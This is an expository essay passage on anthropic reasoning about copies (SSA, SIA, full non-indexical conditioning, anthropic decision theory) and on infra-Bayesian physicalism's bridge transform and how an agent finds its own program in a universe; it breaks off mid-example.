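# Anthropics, copies and simulations in infra-Bayesian physicalism

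## What is the problem of copies, and what are the standard answers?

Infra-Bayesian physicalism (IBP) is a mathematical theory of how an agent that is itself part of the universe should form beliefs and choose actions. Such an agent may have copies. The same program can run on two machines, and in a large enough universe chance alone can produce two brains in the same state. Anthropic reasoning, or anthropics, studies what an observer may infer from its own existence and its place among other observers. Its rules give different results when an observer has copies. Philosophers, statisticians and decision theorists had worked out several competing answers to this problem before IBP appeared.

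### Self-locating uncertainty

Self-locating uncertainty is uncertainty about which observer in the world one is, and full knowledge of what the world is like does not remove it. In Elga's *Defeating Dr. Evil with self-locating belief* (2004), Dr. Evil is in a battlestation on the moon when he learns that a duplicate of him now exists. Even with a complete physical description of both men, he could not work out which one he was, because his duplicate would be reading the same description in the same state of mind. Elga argues that Dr. Evil should consider it equally likely that he is the duplicate or the original. Philosophers describe such cases using centred worlds. A centred world is a possible world with a marked person and time, and Dr. Evil is uncertain between two centred worlds that share the same possible world but differ in which person is marked.

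The problem is harder when the number of copies depends on something the observer wants to know. In a larger version of the philosopher Nick Bostrom's "incubator" thought experiment, a machine has ten sealed rooms, numbered on the outside of the doors. It tosses a fair coin. On heads it creates one observer, in room 1. On tails it creates ten, one in each room. Every observer has the same memories, sees the same four blank walls and knows how the machine works. When one of them wakes up, what credence (degree of belief between 0 and 1) should she have that the coin landed heads?

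### Three rules for a credence

Under Bostrom's self-sampling assumption (SSA), an observer reasons as if she were a random sample from all the observers in her reference class, which is the set of observers she counts herself among. Armstrong (2017), in *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, describes this as two steps. The observer first gives each possible world the probability an outsider would give it, and then treats herself as a random draw from the observers who actually exist in that world. If her reference class is the observers the machine makes, heads and tails start at 1/2 each. She is certain to wake in a blank room either way, so waking leaves her credence in heads at 1/2. Her credence in tails is also 1/2, split equally among the ten rooms at 1/20 each.

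Under the self-indication assumption (SIA) she reasons as if she were a random draw from all the observers she might possibly be, in any world that her evidence leaves open. There are eleven: one in the heads world and ten in the tails world. The two worlds are equally probable to an outsider, so all eleven get the same weight, and her credence in heads is 1/11. (Some authors call this rule "SSA+SIA" and keep the name SIA for the extra weight on worlds with more observers.)

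Full non-indexical conditioning (FNC) takes a different route. Neal (2006), in *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning*, proposes that an observer condition on everything she remembers and experiences, down to the last detail, but leave out the indexical fact that the experiences are hers. Her evidence is then that *someone* has exactly these experiences. Let ε be the probability that any one observer in the rooms has them. On heads there is one chance for it to happen and on tails there are ten, so Bayes' rule gives

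P(heads) = ε / (ε + 1 − (1 − ε)¹⁰).

Neal expects ε to be tiny. Even in rooms built to the same plan, a fly crawls up one wall and down another, and no two hearts beat at quite the same rate. For tiny ε the second term is close to 10ε, and the answer is 1/11, the same as under SIA. But if all ten observers have exactly the same experience, then ε is 1. Someone is certain to have that experience however the coin lands, and the credence in heads is 1/2. (At ε = 1/2 it is about 1/3.)

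Neal's rule gives the answer 1/2, but he would rather exclude this case. He calls perfectly identical experiences arguably impossible in principle, and he restricts his method to universes too small to contain two observers with the same memories. That restriction is reasonable for people but much less so for software. Barlow (2025) points out in *Inference by Multiple Identical Observers* that with an AI as the subject, the rooms can be virtual and the experimenter can control the observations tightly. FNC also has a problem in cosmology. In a universe so large that every possible experience occurs somewhere, the probability that someone has yours is 1 on every theory. As Tomasik observes in *Anthropics without Reference Classes*, FNC then leaves an observer with her prior probabilities and no way to learn which theory is true.

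### The trouble with reference classes

SSA gave 1/2 above because the reference class contained only the machine's own observers. Suppose N other people live outside the rooms, and let the class be all people. An observer in a blank room is now one person out of N + 1 on heads, and one of ten such people out of N + 10 on tails. Neal's general formula for SSA then gives

P(heads) = [1/(N + 1)] / [1/(N + 1) + 10/(N + 10)].

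With no bystanders this is 1/2. With ten it is 2/13, and as N grows it falls towards 1/11. The bystanders have nothing to do with the coin, and the observer knows she is not one of them, yet whether she counts them changes what she believes about the coin toss. Under SIA the size of the class cancels out, provided the class includes everyone she might be.

Defenders of SSA can say that choosing a reference class is no worse than choosing a prior, which every Bayesian has to do. Bostrom argues roughly this. Neal replies that a prior expresses beliefs about the world, whereas the choice of a reference class expresses an ethical judgement, if anything. Tomasik's objection is more fundamental. He argues that nothing in physics distinguishes observers from other things, and asks whether a program that prints one of its own variables would count as an observer, or two mirrors facing each other.

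SSA has another awkward result even with the narrow class. Suppose the observer learns that she is in room 1. She was certain to be there if the coin landed heads, but had only a one in ten chance if it landed tails, so her credence in heads rises from 1/2 to 10/11. Because the machine fills room 1 either way, it could do so before tossing the coin. She would then be 10/11 confident that a fair coin, not yet tossed, will land heads. Under SIA, learning her room raises her credence in heads from 1/11 to 1/2, which is what most people would expect of a fair coin.

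Neal supports this point with a variant in which the machine picks its one room at random on heads, and each of the ten rooms already has a guest in it. A guest who sees an observer appear next to him should conclude that heads has probability 1/11, because an observer was ten times as likely to appear in his room on tails. This is ordinary probability, since the guest is never copied. The observer can talk to him and knows everything he knows, so if she sticks to 1/2, they disagree about the coin even though they have the same information.

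Barlow turns this into a theorem. He asks for a probability measure that satisfies three conditions, besides a mild one about events of probability zero. First, within a given world, the observer spreads her credence evenly over the occupied rooms. Second, an observer who knows her room agrees with an outsider who knows that the room is occupied. Third, the observer gives the coin the same probability an outsider gives it, provided the world has observers. Unless the number of observers is fixed in advance, no measure satisfies all three. Dropping the third condition leads, in cases like this one, to a unique measure, which gives 1/11 here. Keeping the third and dropping the second allows a measure that gives 1/2. SSA and SIA therefore each give up a principle that looks harmless on its own. SIA's consequences become harder to accept as the numbers grow. If the ten rooms are replaced by a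 trillion, someone who follows SIA is almost certain of tails before looking at anything, which is the core of Bostrom's Presumptuous Philosopher objection.

### Deciding without a credence

In February 2015, Tomasik added a note to his essay that called most of his earlier reasoning partly confused. He now held that a person should think of herself as the collection of all her copies and reason from ordinary priors. He referred readers to anthropic decision theory (ADT), Armstrong's proposal to look for the right decision instead of the right credence.

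Armstrong argues against the credences on the grounds that the usual ways of pinning down a probability fail here. If the machine is run many times, half the runs come up heads, but only one observer in eleven lives in a heads run, and the idea of a frequency doesn't determine whether to count runs or observers. Behaviour doesn't determine the probability either, because an agent who uses SSA and treats her choice as evidence about what her copies will choose generally acts just like an agent who uses SIA and ignores them. Dutch book arguments show that someone with incoherent credences will accept a set of bets that is sure to lose, but they cannot separate SSA from SIA without an assumption about how much the copies care about each other's losses.

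ADT for identical agents rests on three principles:

- *Anthropic diachronic consistency*: an agent can commit itself to a future decision, unless its future copy has forgotten the commitment or has different preferences.
- *Irrelevant outside details*: if two problems have identical agents facing identical choices, with the same consequences and the same probabilities, the agents decide alike in both, however the problems came about.
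- *Irrelevant inside details*: if two situations allow the same combinations of linked decisions, and each agent gets the same utility from each combination, the agents decide alike in both.

To apply them to the rooms, suppose every observer is offered a coupon that costs £x and pays £1 if the coin landed tails. Nobody exists before the toss to make a plan, but the principle of irrelevant outside details lets us pretend that the machine made its copies from an original, and diachronic consistency makes the copies carry out her plan. She knows that they will all buy or all refuse. If she adds up everybody's gains, buying is worth ½ · 10(1 − x) − ½ · x, which is positive for any price below 10/11. If she averages over whoever exists, it is worth ½(1 − x) − ½x, which is positive for any price below 1/2. These are the prices that a follower of SIA and a follower of SSA would pay if each looked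 only at her own bet, and Armstrong finds the same split in the better-known Sleeping Beauty problem. Selfish observers are harder to deal with. Their case needs the principle of irrelevant inside details, and there are two ways of being selfish, which lead to different prices.

If the averaging observer also cares about ten bystanders, her top price rises to 11/13, which is the credence in tails that SSA gives when its reference class includes those bystanders. In Armstrong's reading, choosing a reference class corresponds to choosing whom to care about. That seems to me the most useful result in his paper, because it explains why nobody could find a fact that determines the right class.

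Armstrong extends ADT to agents who are not identical by adding linkings, which are restrictions on the joint decisions two agents can reach. A linking is self-confirming if it comes true whenever both agents believe it. An ADT agent adopts a self-confirming linking with any agent that would do the same, then maximises expected utility given that linking, using the outsider's probabilities for the worlds. Armstrong doesn't present this extension as a requirement of rationality. Different agents may want different shares of the gains, and ADT needs a separate rule for dividing the gains.

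### Do these credences measure anything?

Accepting ADT as a guide to action leaves open whether there is a right credence. Adlam (2024), in *Against Self-Location*, argues that for an important class of cases there isn't. She calls self-locating uncertainty *pure* when all the candidates are in the same possible world, as with the question "given tails, which room am I in?", and *superficial* when they are in different worlds. Someone who wakes without an alarm and wonders what time it is has the superficial kind. A biological process determined when she woke, and she can study that process, but no process determines which of several duplicates a person is.

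In the practical half of Adlam's argument, identical copies must follow the same betting strategy, so none of them can find a strategy that favours herself. Each can only choose a strategy S that maximises a weighted sum of everyone's winnings, Σ cᵢWᵢ(S), where Wᵢ is what copy i wins and cᵢ is how much that win matters. Once she has chosen the weights, the credences that serve her best are pᵢ = cᵢ/Σc, and she has nothing left to find out. A gambler betting on a die, by contrast, still has to learn how often each face comes up after he has settled on wanting money. Adlam's *Questioning Self-Location* (2026) gives the example of seven duplicates with hair in the seven colours of the rainbow. If the red-haired one will die shortly after the experiment, they may reasonably all bet in a way that benefits the other six, and they then act as if each were certain that her hair isn't red. Adlam concludes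 that rationality doesn't dictate these credences, because it doesn't dictate whom to care about.

Defenders of indifference answer that what to believe is a separate question from how to bet. In *Center Indifference and Skepticism* (2024), Builes considers two duplicates in indistinguishable rooms and argues that 1/2 is the only credence in being in a given room that isn't arbitrary. The usual reasons for preferring one hypothesis, such as simplicity, don't apply, because both rooms are occupied on either hypothesis. He also argues from disagreement. Suppose you think you are probably in the first room, and whoever is in the second will soon be tortured. Your duplicate has the same evidence and also thinks they are probably in the first room. Each of you then thinks the other is probably the one in danger, although neither knows anything the other doesn't. If you both have equal credences,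 you no longer disagree.

I find this persuasive against anyone who holds uneven credences as a *belief* about where she is. It is less persuasive against Adlam, who can grant that equal shares are the symmetrical choice and ask why anyone should have to follow symmetry. Even if Builes is right, his principle doesn't determine how much credence to give to the machine's coin landing tails. It only divides that credence evenly among the ten rooms, which SSA and SIA both do already.

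Giving up equal shares also causes problems. In *Indifference and Bias in Self-Locating Probability*, Dogramaci, Goldstein and colleagues (2026) examine a bias against being a deceived observer. They are motivated by the problem of Boltzmann brains, which random fluctuations assemble for a moment, complete with false memories. If most observers with your experience were Boltzmann brains, equal shares would force you to reject the cosmology or doubt your senses. But the bias changes the probabilities of ordinary chance events. In their example, one undeceived person lives on Monday, and a fair coin then decides whether Tuesday's only person is deceived (heads) or not (tails). Suppose a deceived person gets a tenth of the weight of an undeceived one, and on Monday the coin still counts as fair. The prior probability of heads is then 1.1/3.1, or about 0.35. Pittard, in *Advancing the Boltzmann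 Brain Skeptical Challenge*, answers some earlier objections to equal shares from Dogramaci and Schoenfield, who largely accept his answer in the 2026 draft, which they co-wrote.

### Where IBP starts

Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel published IBP in late 2021 in *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*. They start from the fact that modern physics gives no observer a privileged role. A hypothesis written from an agent's point of view therefore needs "bridge rules" to specify where in the universe the agent is. An IBP hypothesis is written from no one's point of view. It is a joint belief about what programs output and what state the physical world is in. The agent then locates itself by working out on which inputs the universe runs the agent's source code. If the observers in the ten rooms are runs of one program on one input, such a hypothesis can describe all ten rooms but cannot express the claim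 "I am the one in room 4", so there is no credence to divide among the rooms.

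## How does the theory decide which computations a universe runs?

To find itself in a universe, an IBP agent has to know which programs the universe runs. Kosoy and Appel's criterion for this makes no reference to machines, because they wanted to do without bridge rules. People usually identify a running program by pointing to a machine and explaining which voltages stand for which bits, and that explanation is itself a bridge rule.

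In an interview on the podcast AXRP, Kosoy informally described a test that compares the physical worlds that go with a program outputting 0 to those that go with it outputting 1. If they look the same, you can't be sure that the universe runs the program. If they have nothing in common, the universe certainly runs it. If they partly overlap, the size of the overlap determines the probability that the universe runs it.

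Suppose someone runs a program on her computer without knowing what number will appear on the screen. She knows the number will be the program's output, so a different output would have meant a different number on the screen. But if nobody and nothing has ever computed a program's output, a different output would have left the world exactly as it is.

One of the two suppositions is always mathematically false, like supposing that 7 × 9 is 42. An agent can treat both as possible only while it is uncertain about the output, and IBP works only if this uncertainty is of a particular kind.

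### Uncertainty without a single probability

Under Knightian uncertainty, an agent has no single probability for an event. In IBP, the agent's belief is a set of probability measures, and the agent judges each option by its worst expected result across the set. Suppose an agent knows only that a coin's chance of landing heads is between 0.3 and 0.6, and it must choose between losing £1 on heads, losing £1 on tails, and paying 50p whatever happens. The expected loss could be as high as 60p for the first option and 70p for the second, so the agent pays the 50p. An agent with a single probability p for heads would never strictly prefer to pay, because either p or 1 − p is at most 1/2, so at least one of the bets has an expected loss of 50p or less.

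The ultraprobability of an event is the highest probability that the set allows, which is 0.6 for heads and 0.7 for tails. These add up to more than 1. The lowest probability of heads is 0.3, which is 1 minus the ultraprobability of tails.

On AXRP, Kosoy used an example to explain why the theory doesn't average over the set to get a single probability. An agent sees one bit a day. The bits on even days follow a pattern that it could learn, but it has no idea what produces the bits on odd days. If it treats the odd-day bits as fair coin tosses when only a third of them are ones, ordinary Bayesian updating can fail to find the right theory, even for the bits on even days. An agent with a set of measures does at least as well as its worst case over that set, provided the true process is in it.

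IBP also allows contributions, which are measures whose total mass can be less than 1. A contribution θ on a finite set X gives each x in X a number θ(x) ≥ 0, and the total can't exceed 1. Mass goes missing when an agent supposes something. To suppose that the coin lands heads, the agent keeps only the contributions that put no mass on tails, without scaling them up. If its belief was exactly 0.3 for heads, the largest contribution left has 0.3 on heads, and the missing 0.7 adds nothing to the expected loss.

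A belief in IBP is a set Θ of contributions that includes its own boundary, every mixture of its members, and every contribution smaller than one of its members. (The technical name is a homogeneous ultracontribution, or an ultradistribution if at least one member has total mass 1.) The agent evaluates a loss function f by

Θ(f) = max θ(f), taken over all θ in Θ,

where θ(f) is the sum of θ(x)f(x) over all x. The ultraprobability of an event is the same formula with f equal to 1 on the event and 0 elsewhere.

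### Programs, physical states and settled facts

The agent's beliefs cover two sets. The first, Γ, contains the computational universes. Each member y of Γ assigns an output to every program on a fixed list. With two programs that each output one bit, Γ has four members: 00, 01, 10 and 11. Only one of them is mathematically correct, and the agent may not know which. y assigns an output even to programs that never halt. Kosoy points out on AXRP that this does no harm, since the agent will never see evidence for or against that output.

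The second set, Φ, contains the possible states of the physical universe, where a state is a complete history. Φ can differ between hypotheses, so one hypothesis may describe the world in terms of tables and chairs and another in terms of atoms.

A physicalist hypothesis Θ is an ultradistribution over pairs (y, x), with y from Γ and x from Φ. The simplest kind combines complete Knightian uncertainty about y with a rule φ that assigns each y a probability distribution φ(y) over physical states. The rule can tie physics to computation, for instance by making the number on a screen equal to a program's output. According to Kosoy, the agent starts with a prior over hypotheses with every sort of tie, or none, and narrows them down with evidence, so nobody has to write the ties in by hand.

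To express which programs a universe runs, IBP adds a third variable, α. This is the set of computational universes that the physical facts leave open, so a small α means that physics settles a lot. With the two one-bit programs:

- If α is the whole of Γ, physics settles nothing and the universe runs neither program.
- If α = {00, 01}, physics settles that the first program outputs 0. The universe runs the first program but not the second.
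- If α = {00, 11}, physics settles that the two outputs agree, but not what they are.
- If α = {00}, the universe runs both programs.

The third case is why the theory works with settled facts rather than a list of running programs. Physics can settle a relation between two outputs without settling either output.

### The bridge transform

The bridge transform takes a belief Θ about pairs (y, x) and returns a belief Br(Θ) about triples (y, α, x). *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* gives the rule as Definition 1.1. Written out in full, a contribution θ on triples belongs to Br(Θ) exactly when it meets two conditions:

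1. θ(y, α, x) is greater than 0 only if y is in α.
2. For every map s from Γ to Γ, the contribution θₛ belongs to Θ, where θₛ(y′, x) is the sum of θ(y, α, x) over all y and α such that s(y) = y′ and y′ is in α.

The first condition requires the physical facts to be true: they can never rule out the actual computational universe.

The second is a test of whether α is left open. We take any function s that rewrites the computational universe and change every y to s(y), keeping the physical state and the settled facts the same. We then delete any mass that contradicts the settled facts. The original belief must already have allowed what remains, because if physics leaves y′ open in state x, replacing y with y′ without changing x should give a world that the agent already considered possible.

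For example, suppose Θ allows a physical state A with any of three computational universes, and a state B with only the first two. In state A, α may contain all three. In state B, α can't contain the third, because rewriting y as the third would produce a pair that Θ excludes. State B therefore rules out the third as the true computational universe. Kosoy and Appel prove the general version as Proposition 2.7.

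Ignoring α in Br(Θ) gives back exactly the original belief Θ. If s changes nothing, the second condition requires θ, with α ignored, to belong to Θ, and *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism Proofs Part I* shows that every member of Θ arises this way. The same appendix restates the second condition as an inequality that is easier to use. For every map s and every function g with values between 0 and 1, the expected value of g(s(y), x), counting only cases where s(y) is in α, is at most Θ(g).

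Kosoy and Appel support this definition with the intuition about rewriting, but they rest most of their case on the transform's mathematical properties. *Interpreting Quantum Mechanics in Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, which applies the theory to quantum measurement, questions whether the definition should use every map s. A computational universe is a list of program outputs, and a map that scrambles whole lists arbitrarily ignores that structure, so using all such maps "doesn't feel fully principled as of now". This doubt matters little for the two results below, because their proofs get the upper limits from the map that changes nothing and from constant maps, which send every computational universe to the same one. A revised definition that kept those maps and dropped some of the others would give the same answers.

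### One program with one bit of output

Let there be a single program that outputs 0 or 1, and let the agent be completely uncertain which. Physics follows the distribution φ(0) if the output is 0 and φ(1) if it is 1. The universe fails to run the program when α = {0, 1}. Proposition 2.6 gives the ultraprobability of that event:

highest probability that the universe doesn't run the program = 1 − d(φ(0), φ(1)).

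Here d is the total variation distance, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are. It equals 1 minus their overlap, which is found by taking the smaller of the two probabilities for each physical state and adding these up. The ultraprobability in Proposition 2.6 is therefore the overlap.

Kosoy and Appel state the result without numbers, but a lamp that is either green or red is enough to illustrate it.

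| | Chance of green if the output is 0 | Chance of green if the output is 1 | Distance | Highest probability that the universe doesn't run the program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The lamp displays the output | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| The lamp partly depends on the output | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| The lamp ignores the output | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |

The middle row shows how the definition works. Some mass may leave the output open while the lamp is green. The constant map to 0 moves all of this mass to "output 0, green", where Θ allows at most 0.8. The constant map to 1 moves it to "output 1, green", where Θ allows at most 0.3, so this mass is at most 0.3. For red, the two limits are 0.2 and 0.7, so the mass is at most 0.2. The total mass that leaves the output open is therefore at most 0.5.

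The following contribution, in which the output is 0, reaches this limit. On green, physics leaves the output open for a mass of 0.3 and settles it as 0 for the remaining 0.5. On red, the output is open for the whole mass of 0.2. Rewriting 0 as 1 deletes the 0.5, because an output of 1 contradicts the settled fact. This leaves 0.3 on green and 0.2 on red, which Θ allows because its limits when the output is 1 are 0.3 on green and 0.7 on red.

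Proposition 2.5 gives a more intuitive way to read the number. The lamp in the middle row behaves as if a hidden fair coin determined how it works. Half the time it displays the output, with green for 0 and red for 1. The other half it shows green with probability 0.6 regardless of the output. The probability of green is therefore 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.8 when the output is 0, and 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 when it is 1. In any such description, the lamp depends on the program at least half the time. A weak dependence therefore means that the universe may well not run the program, rather than that it runs the program to a small degree.

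An agent with several hypotheses has to transform each one before averaging them. Suppose the lamp shows green for 0 and red for 1 under one hypothesis, and the reverse under another. The universe runs the program under both. If the agent first averaged the hypotheses with equal weight, the lamp would be green with probability 1/2 whatever the program's output, and the dependence would disappear. IBP therefore transforms each hypothesis separately, drops the physical state, and then averages the results using the prior weights. Each hypothesis may also have its own Φ, in which case the agent couldn't simply average them first.

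### When physics records what the agent does

Most interesting cases involve a program that takes inputs, such as the agent's own program, which takes a history of actions and observations and returns the next action. If the only programs considered are the agent's responses to different histories, a computational universe is equivalent to a policy, which specifies what the agent would do in every situation.

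Proposition 4.1 covers hypotheses in which the policy affects physics in one way only. Each physical state x is consistent with some policies and inconsistent with others, because it contains a record of some of the agent's actions. There is a single weight w(x) for each state, and

probability of x under policy y = w(x) if y is consistent with x, and 0 otherwise.

A change of policy can make a state impossible, but it can't change how likely a state is if that state remains possible. Under these conditions, the largest α can be in state x is the set of all policies consistent with x. Physics determines the actions recorded in x but need not determine any others. The proposition also applies when the agent has Knightian uncertainty about the weights.

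Suppose an agent sees the result of a fair coin flip, then moves left (L) or right (R). It has four possible policies, LL, LR, RL and RR, where the first letter is the response to heads and the second is the response to tails. There are also four physical states, each of weight 1/2: heads and L, heads and R, tails and L, and tails and R. The weights add up to 2, but each policy is consistent with only two of the states, so the probabilities under any one policy add up to 1. If the coin lands heads and the agent moves left, the consistent policies are LL and LR, and α can be {LL, LR}. This state determines the agent's response to heads but not its response to tails. The universe has therefore run the agent's program on the input "heads", but nothing shows that it has also run it on "tails".

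In the proof, Proposition 2.7 excludes from α any policy inconsistent with x, so α can contain at most the consistent policies. It can contain all of them because replacing the policy with any other one never leaves more mass than Θ allows. If the new policy contradicts the record, the second condition deletes the mass. If it is consistent with the record, the mass is still w(x), which is exactly what Θ allows for the new policy. *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* uses the result to show that, as it should, IBP agrees with the ordinary theory of agents when an agent has a clear boundary and one life, and its world responds only to what it actually does. In that case, a policy has the same worst-case expected loss in both theories.

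The restriction on how the policy affects physics is essential. It makes an accurate prediction count as a run of the agent's program if the prediction affects the world. Suppose a device works out what the agent would do on tails and, if the answer is R, replaces the fair coin with one that lands heads with probability 3/4. "Heads and L" then has probability 3/4 under policy LR but 1/2 under LL. The constant map to LL therefore means that "heads and L" can leave LL open with probability at most 1/2. In the other 1/4, α is just {LR}, so physics determines what the agent does on tails even though the coin landed heads. The coin lands tails with probability 1/4, so the universe runs the agent's program on "tails" with total probability at least 1/2.

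### Why a single probability distribution will not do

Suppose an ordinary Bayesian gives the one-bit program a probability of 0.7 of outputting 0 and 0.3 of outputting 1, and the lamp ignores the program. Common sense says that nothing shows the universe running it. Now take any contribution of total mass 1 in the bridge transform of this belief. With α ignored, it must put exactly 0.7 on output 0 and 0.3 on output 1. If any of the 0.3 left the output open, the constant map to 0 would add it to the 0.7 already there, and the total would be more than the belief allows. The constant map to 1 rules out the other case in the same way. Physics must therefore settle the output every time, and the program counts as running although nothing depends on it. (Contributions with missing mass escape this argument, but even they can leave the output open with a probability of at most 0.3.)

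Complete Knightian uncertainty avoids the problem because the set then contains a distribution with all its mass on 0 and another with all its mass on 1. Rewriting one output as the other therefore always gives a distribution that is already in the set.

Ordinary probability also fails when an agent considers acting differently than it expects to. Suppose the agent is certain that its program will output "left", and evaluates outputting "right". It keeps only the contributions that put no mass on "left". The only such contribution has no mass at all, so the expected loss is 0. If losses can't be negative, this is the lowest possible loss, so the agent would rate every action it was certain not to take as perfect.

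A related objection applies to IBP itself. If the agent already knows a mathematical fact, such as the value of 2 + 2, and its hypothesis includes that fact, then every α settles it. The universe then counts as running 2 + 2 even if nobody is adding, so whether a computation runs seems to depend on which agent is considering it. Kosoy and Appel reply that the agent is part of the universe, so its physical state records any fact it has learned. A second agent who knew that the first was rational and would learn the fact should then agree that physics settles it.

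The reply is reasonable for facts that an agent has learned and stored, but it doesn't show that two agents with different hypotheses will agree about which computations a third part of the universe runs. Kosoy and Appel leave that question open and suggest looking for theorems about when such agents must agree.

### Why the transform can never rule a program out

In the bottom row of the table, the ultraprobability that the universe doesn't run the program is 1. This doesn't mean that the universe doesn't run it, because the transform never rules out a run. For any contribution that Θ allows, we can let physics settle everything, so that α contains only the true computational universe. Rewriting y then either changes nothing or contradicts α, in which case the mass disappears. Both conditions hold, so it is always possible that the universe runs every program on the list. As *Interpreting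 Quantum Mechanics in Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* notes for the agent's own program, the ultraprobability of a run is always 1 and so carries no information. The ultraprobability that there is no run is more useful. If it is 0.5, the universe runs the program with a probability of at least 0.5, but if it is 1, the transform doesn't guarantee any chance of a run.

Kosoy and Appel defend this one-sidedness by considering what happens when an agent describes the world in more detail. Suppose that the lamp's colour does not depend on the program's output, but a more detailed description of the same world includes a memory chip that stores the output. In terms of lamp colours alone, the distance between the two distributions is 0. With the chip included, it is 1, and the universe certainly runs the program. If the coarse description had ruled the program out, the detailed one would have contradicted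 it. Under the actual definition, the extra detail only narrows down what the coarse description had left open (Proposition 2.10). Some details, such as dust whose position depends only on the lamp's colour, settle no further facts about programs.

The drawback of this is the monotonicity principle, which requires that running more computations never makes things worse for the agent. Marcus Ogren's *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (2025) removes the requirement with a "conservative" bridge transform, which starts from the contributions in which α is as large as possible. This version can represent a universe not running a program, but unlike in the original, a more precise belief can bring in new possibilities. Ogren's example has two computational universes and one physical state. An agent that is completely uncertain between the two universes confidently concludes that physics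 settles nothing. If it then narrows its belief to the first universe, it concludes that physics settles everything, a possibility it had previously excluded.

Kosoy and Appel considered a similar repair in 2021 and expected it to damage the agent's ability to learn. Ogren calls the lack of a learning theory for physicalist agents the largest remaining gap in IBP, so it is still unclear how much the repair would harm that ability.

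## How does an agent find itself in a universe?

An agent that can work out which programs a universe runs can look for its own program among them. In IBP, this search replaces the bridge rules used in older theories of ideal agents.

### What a bridge rule costs

A Cartesian agent is separate from its environment and interacts with it only through actions and observations. The best-known example is AIXI, an idealised agent that considers every computable explanation of its observations and halves an explanation's prior weight for each extra bit of length. These explanations, or hypotheses, have to predict what the agent will observe, and the laws of physics don't do that on their own. Kosoy told AXRP host Daniel Filan that physics describes quantum fields and particles, not what her eyes will see when she turns her head two degrees to the right. A Cartesian hypothesis therefore also needs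 a bridge rule, which specifies where the agent's camera is, how the fields there become pixel values, and how the agent's commands affect the fields in its motors.

A Cartesian agent would also express its self-locating beliefs through the bridge rule. In the example of the machine that fills one blank room on heads and ten on tails, the ten tails hypotheses share the same physics and differ only in which room the bridge rule picks out. If bridge rules pick out a room by its position, using the same number of bits for every room, then one rule fits the observer's experience on heads and ten fit it on tails, so her credence in heads is 1/11, as under SIA. If bridge rules instead number the observers who exist, picking out one of the ten observers on tails takes about 3.3 more bits (log₂ 10). Each tails hypothesis then gets a tenth of the weight of the heads hypothesis, so her credence in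 heads is 1/2, as under SSA. Kosoy and Appel don't discuss this case, but these results follow from halving a hypothesis's weight for every additional bit. AIXI's prior includes bridge rules of both kinds, so its answer depends partly on which kind is shorter in its programming language.

The main motive for IBP was a different fault, which *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* calls the problem of privilege. If someone throws a towel over the agent's camera, every pixel turns black. One hypothesis is that ordinary physics holds until all the pixels are black, and that the fine-structure constant, which sets the strength of electromagnetism, then doubles. "All pixels black" is short to state in a language of pixels, so this hypothesis is only slightly longer than ordinary physics and keeps a fair share of the prior weight. In a language of fields and particles, a camera is very complicated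 to describe, so a law of nature that mentioned one would be extremely long. Kosoy and Appel add that a Cartesian agent initially finds it about as plausible that it is a clump of dust in outer space as that it is a robot, because the two bridge rules are about equally long. Simulators could exploit the same weakness by offering the agent a shorter bridge rule.

One possible reply is that an agent has to learn its bridge rule only once. An ideal predictor makes a number of mistakes roughly proportional to the length of the true hypothesis, so a bridge rule that adds a kilobyte to the hypothesis adds a proportionate number of mistakes, after which the predictor knows where its camera is. Kosoy and Appel answer that practical learning algorithms can make many more mistakes than this. An agent that has to guess a password of n binary digits may need about 2ⁿ attempts, so ten more digits mean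 about a thousand times as many attempts. The towel causes trouble even for a fast learner, because nothing the agent sees before the towel lands is evidence against the strange hypothesis.

### Searching for one's own source code

A program can obtain its own text by a standard trick called quining. Let G be the agent's program, and G(h) the action it returns given the history h.

Kosoy uses the example of a red room to illustrate the search for G. The agent wants to know whether a hypothesis implies that it will see a red room, so it considers its own program with "red room" as the input. It supposes first that the program outputs "lift the left hand", and then that it outputs "lift the right hand". If the physical universe would differ between the two cases, the agent can expect to see a red room. If not, the hypothesis gives it no reason to expect one.

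This works even if the hypothesis doesn't mention a camera. It also works if the robot's arms are disconnected, because its choice of hand still changes the voltages in its processor, and a description of the physical state that includes those voltages is enough to find the robot.

It may look as if the length of the bridge rule has only moved into the source code, which is long too. But the agent already has its source code and doesn't have to guess it, so no hypothesis pays for it. Kosoy and Appel point out that one could rewrite the theory, for a selfish agent, as a Cartesian theory with a peculiar prior, and that writing down this prior would take the agent's source code. A Cartesian agent could come to believe in it only by paying for every bit of that code. AIXI couldn't do so at all, because it is uncomputable and has no finite code. (Kosoy told Filan that a Cartesian agent with a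 computer might get round this if the computer could run a short version of the agent's program.)

In the towel example, the strange hypothesis now needs extra description, because it would have to describe the agent to make physics depend on what the agent sees. Kosoy and Appel estimate that this adds about the length of the agent's source code.

### Which histories the agent answers for

To make decisions, an agent needs to do more than find every run of G. Someone could start G with a made-up past, and the agent needs to know whether to take responsibility for what G does then. Kosoy and Appel answer this question with Definition 1.5.

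A history is a sequence of actions and observations that ends with an observation. The empty history, before anything has happened, also counts. As before, y assigns an output to every program, and α is the set of computational universes that the physical facts leave open. A history h is *instantiated*, relative to y and α, when it meets two conditions:

1. Wherever h contains an earlier history g followed by an action a, every computational universe in α has G(g) = a.
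2. h is the beginning of some complete sequence of actions and observations that is consistent with y.

The first condition requires that physics determine what the program did at every earlier step, and that this match h. In Kosoy and Appel's set-up, the agent can also run other programs on a computer, and the second condition excludes histories in which that computer has returned a wrong output.

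The *fair counterfactual* for a policy π contains the pairs (y, α) in which G follows π on every instantiated history. To evaluate π, the agent takes its belief after the bridge transform, supposes that the fair counterfactual holds, and computes the worst-case expected loss. It chooses the policy with the lowest such loss.

Kosoy and Appel compare this with a "naive" counterfactual, in which G follows π on all histories, instantiated or not. That is how an agent would reason under updateless decision theory, which tells it to choose the policy that looks best before any evidence comes in. A small example, which is not theirs but follows from their definitions, shows the difference. An agent can run a test and then either press a button or leave it alone. It wants a certain program V to run, and its loss is 1 if physics leaves V's output open and 0 if physics settles it. There are two hypotheses:

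- In the honest universe, with prior weight 1/3, the test turns on a green light, and V runs if the agent then presses the button.
- In the forged universe, with prior weight 2/3, nobody ever runs the agent from the beginning. Someone runs it once, on the ready-made history "I ran the test and saw green", and V runs only if the program *doesn't* press.

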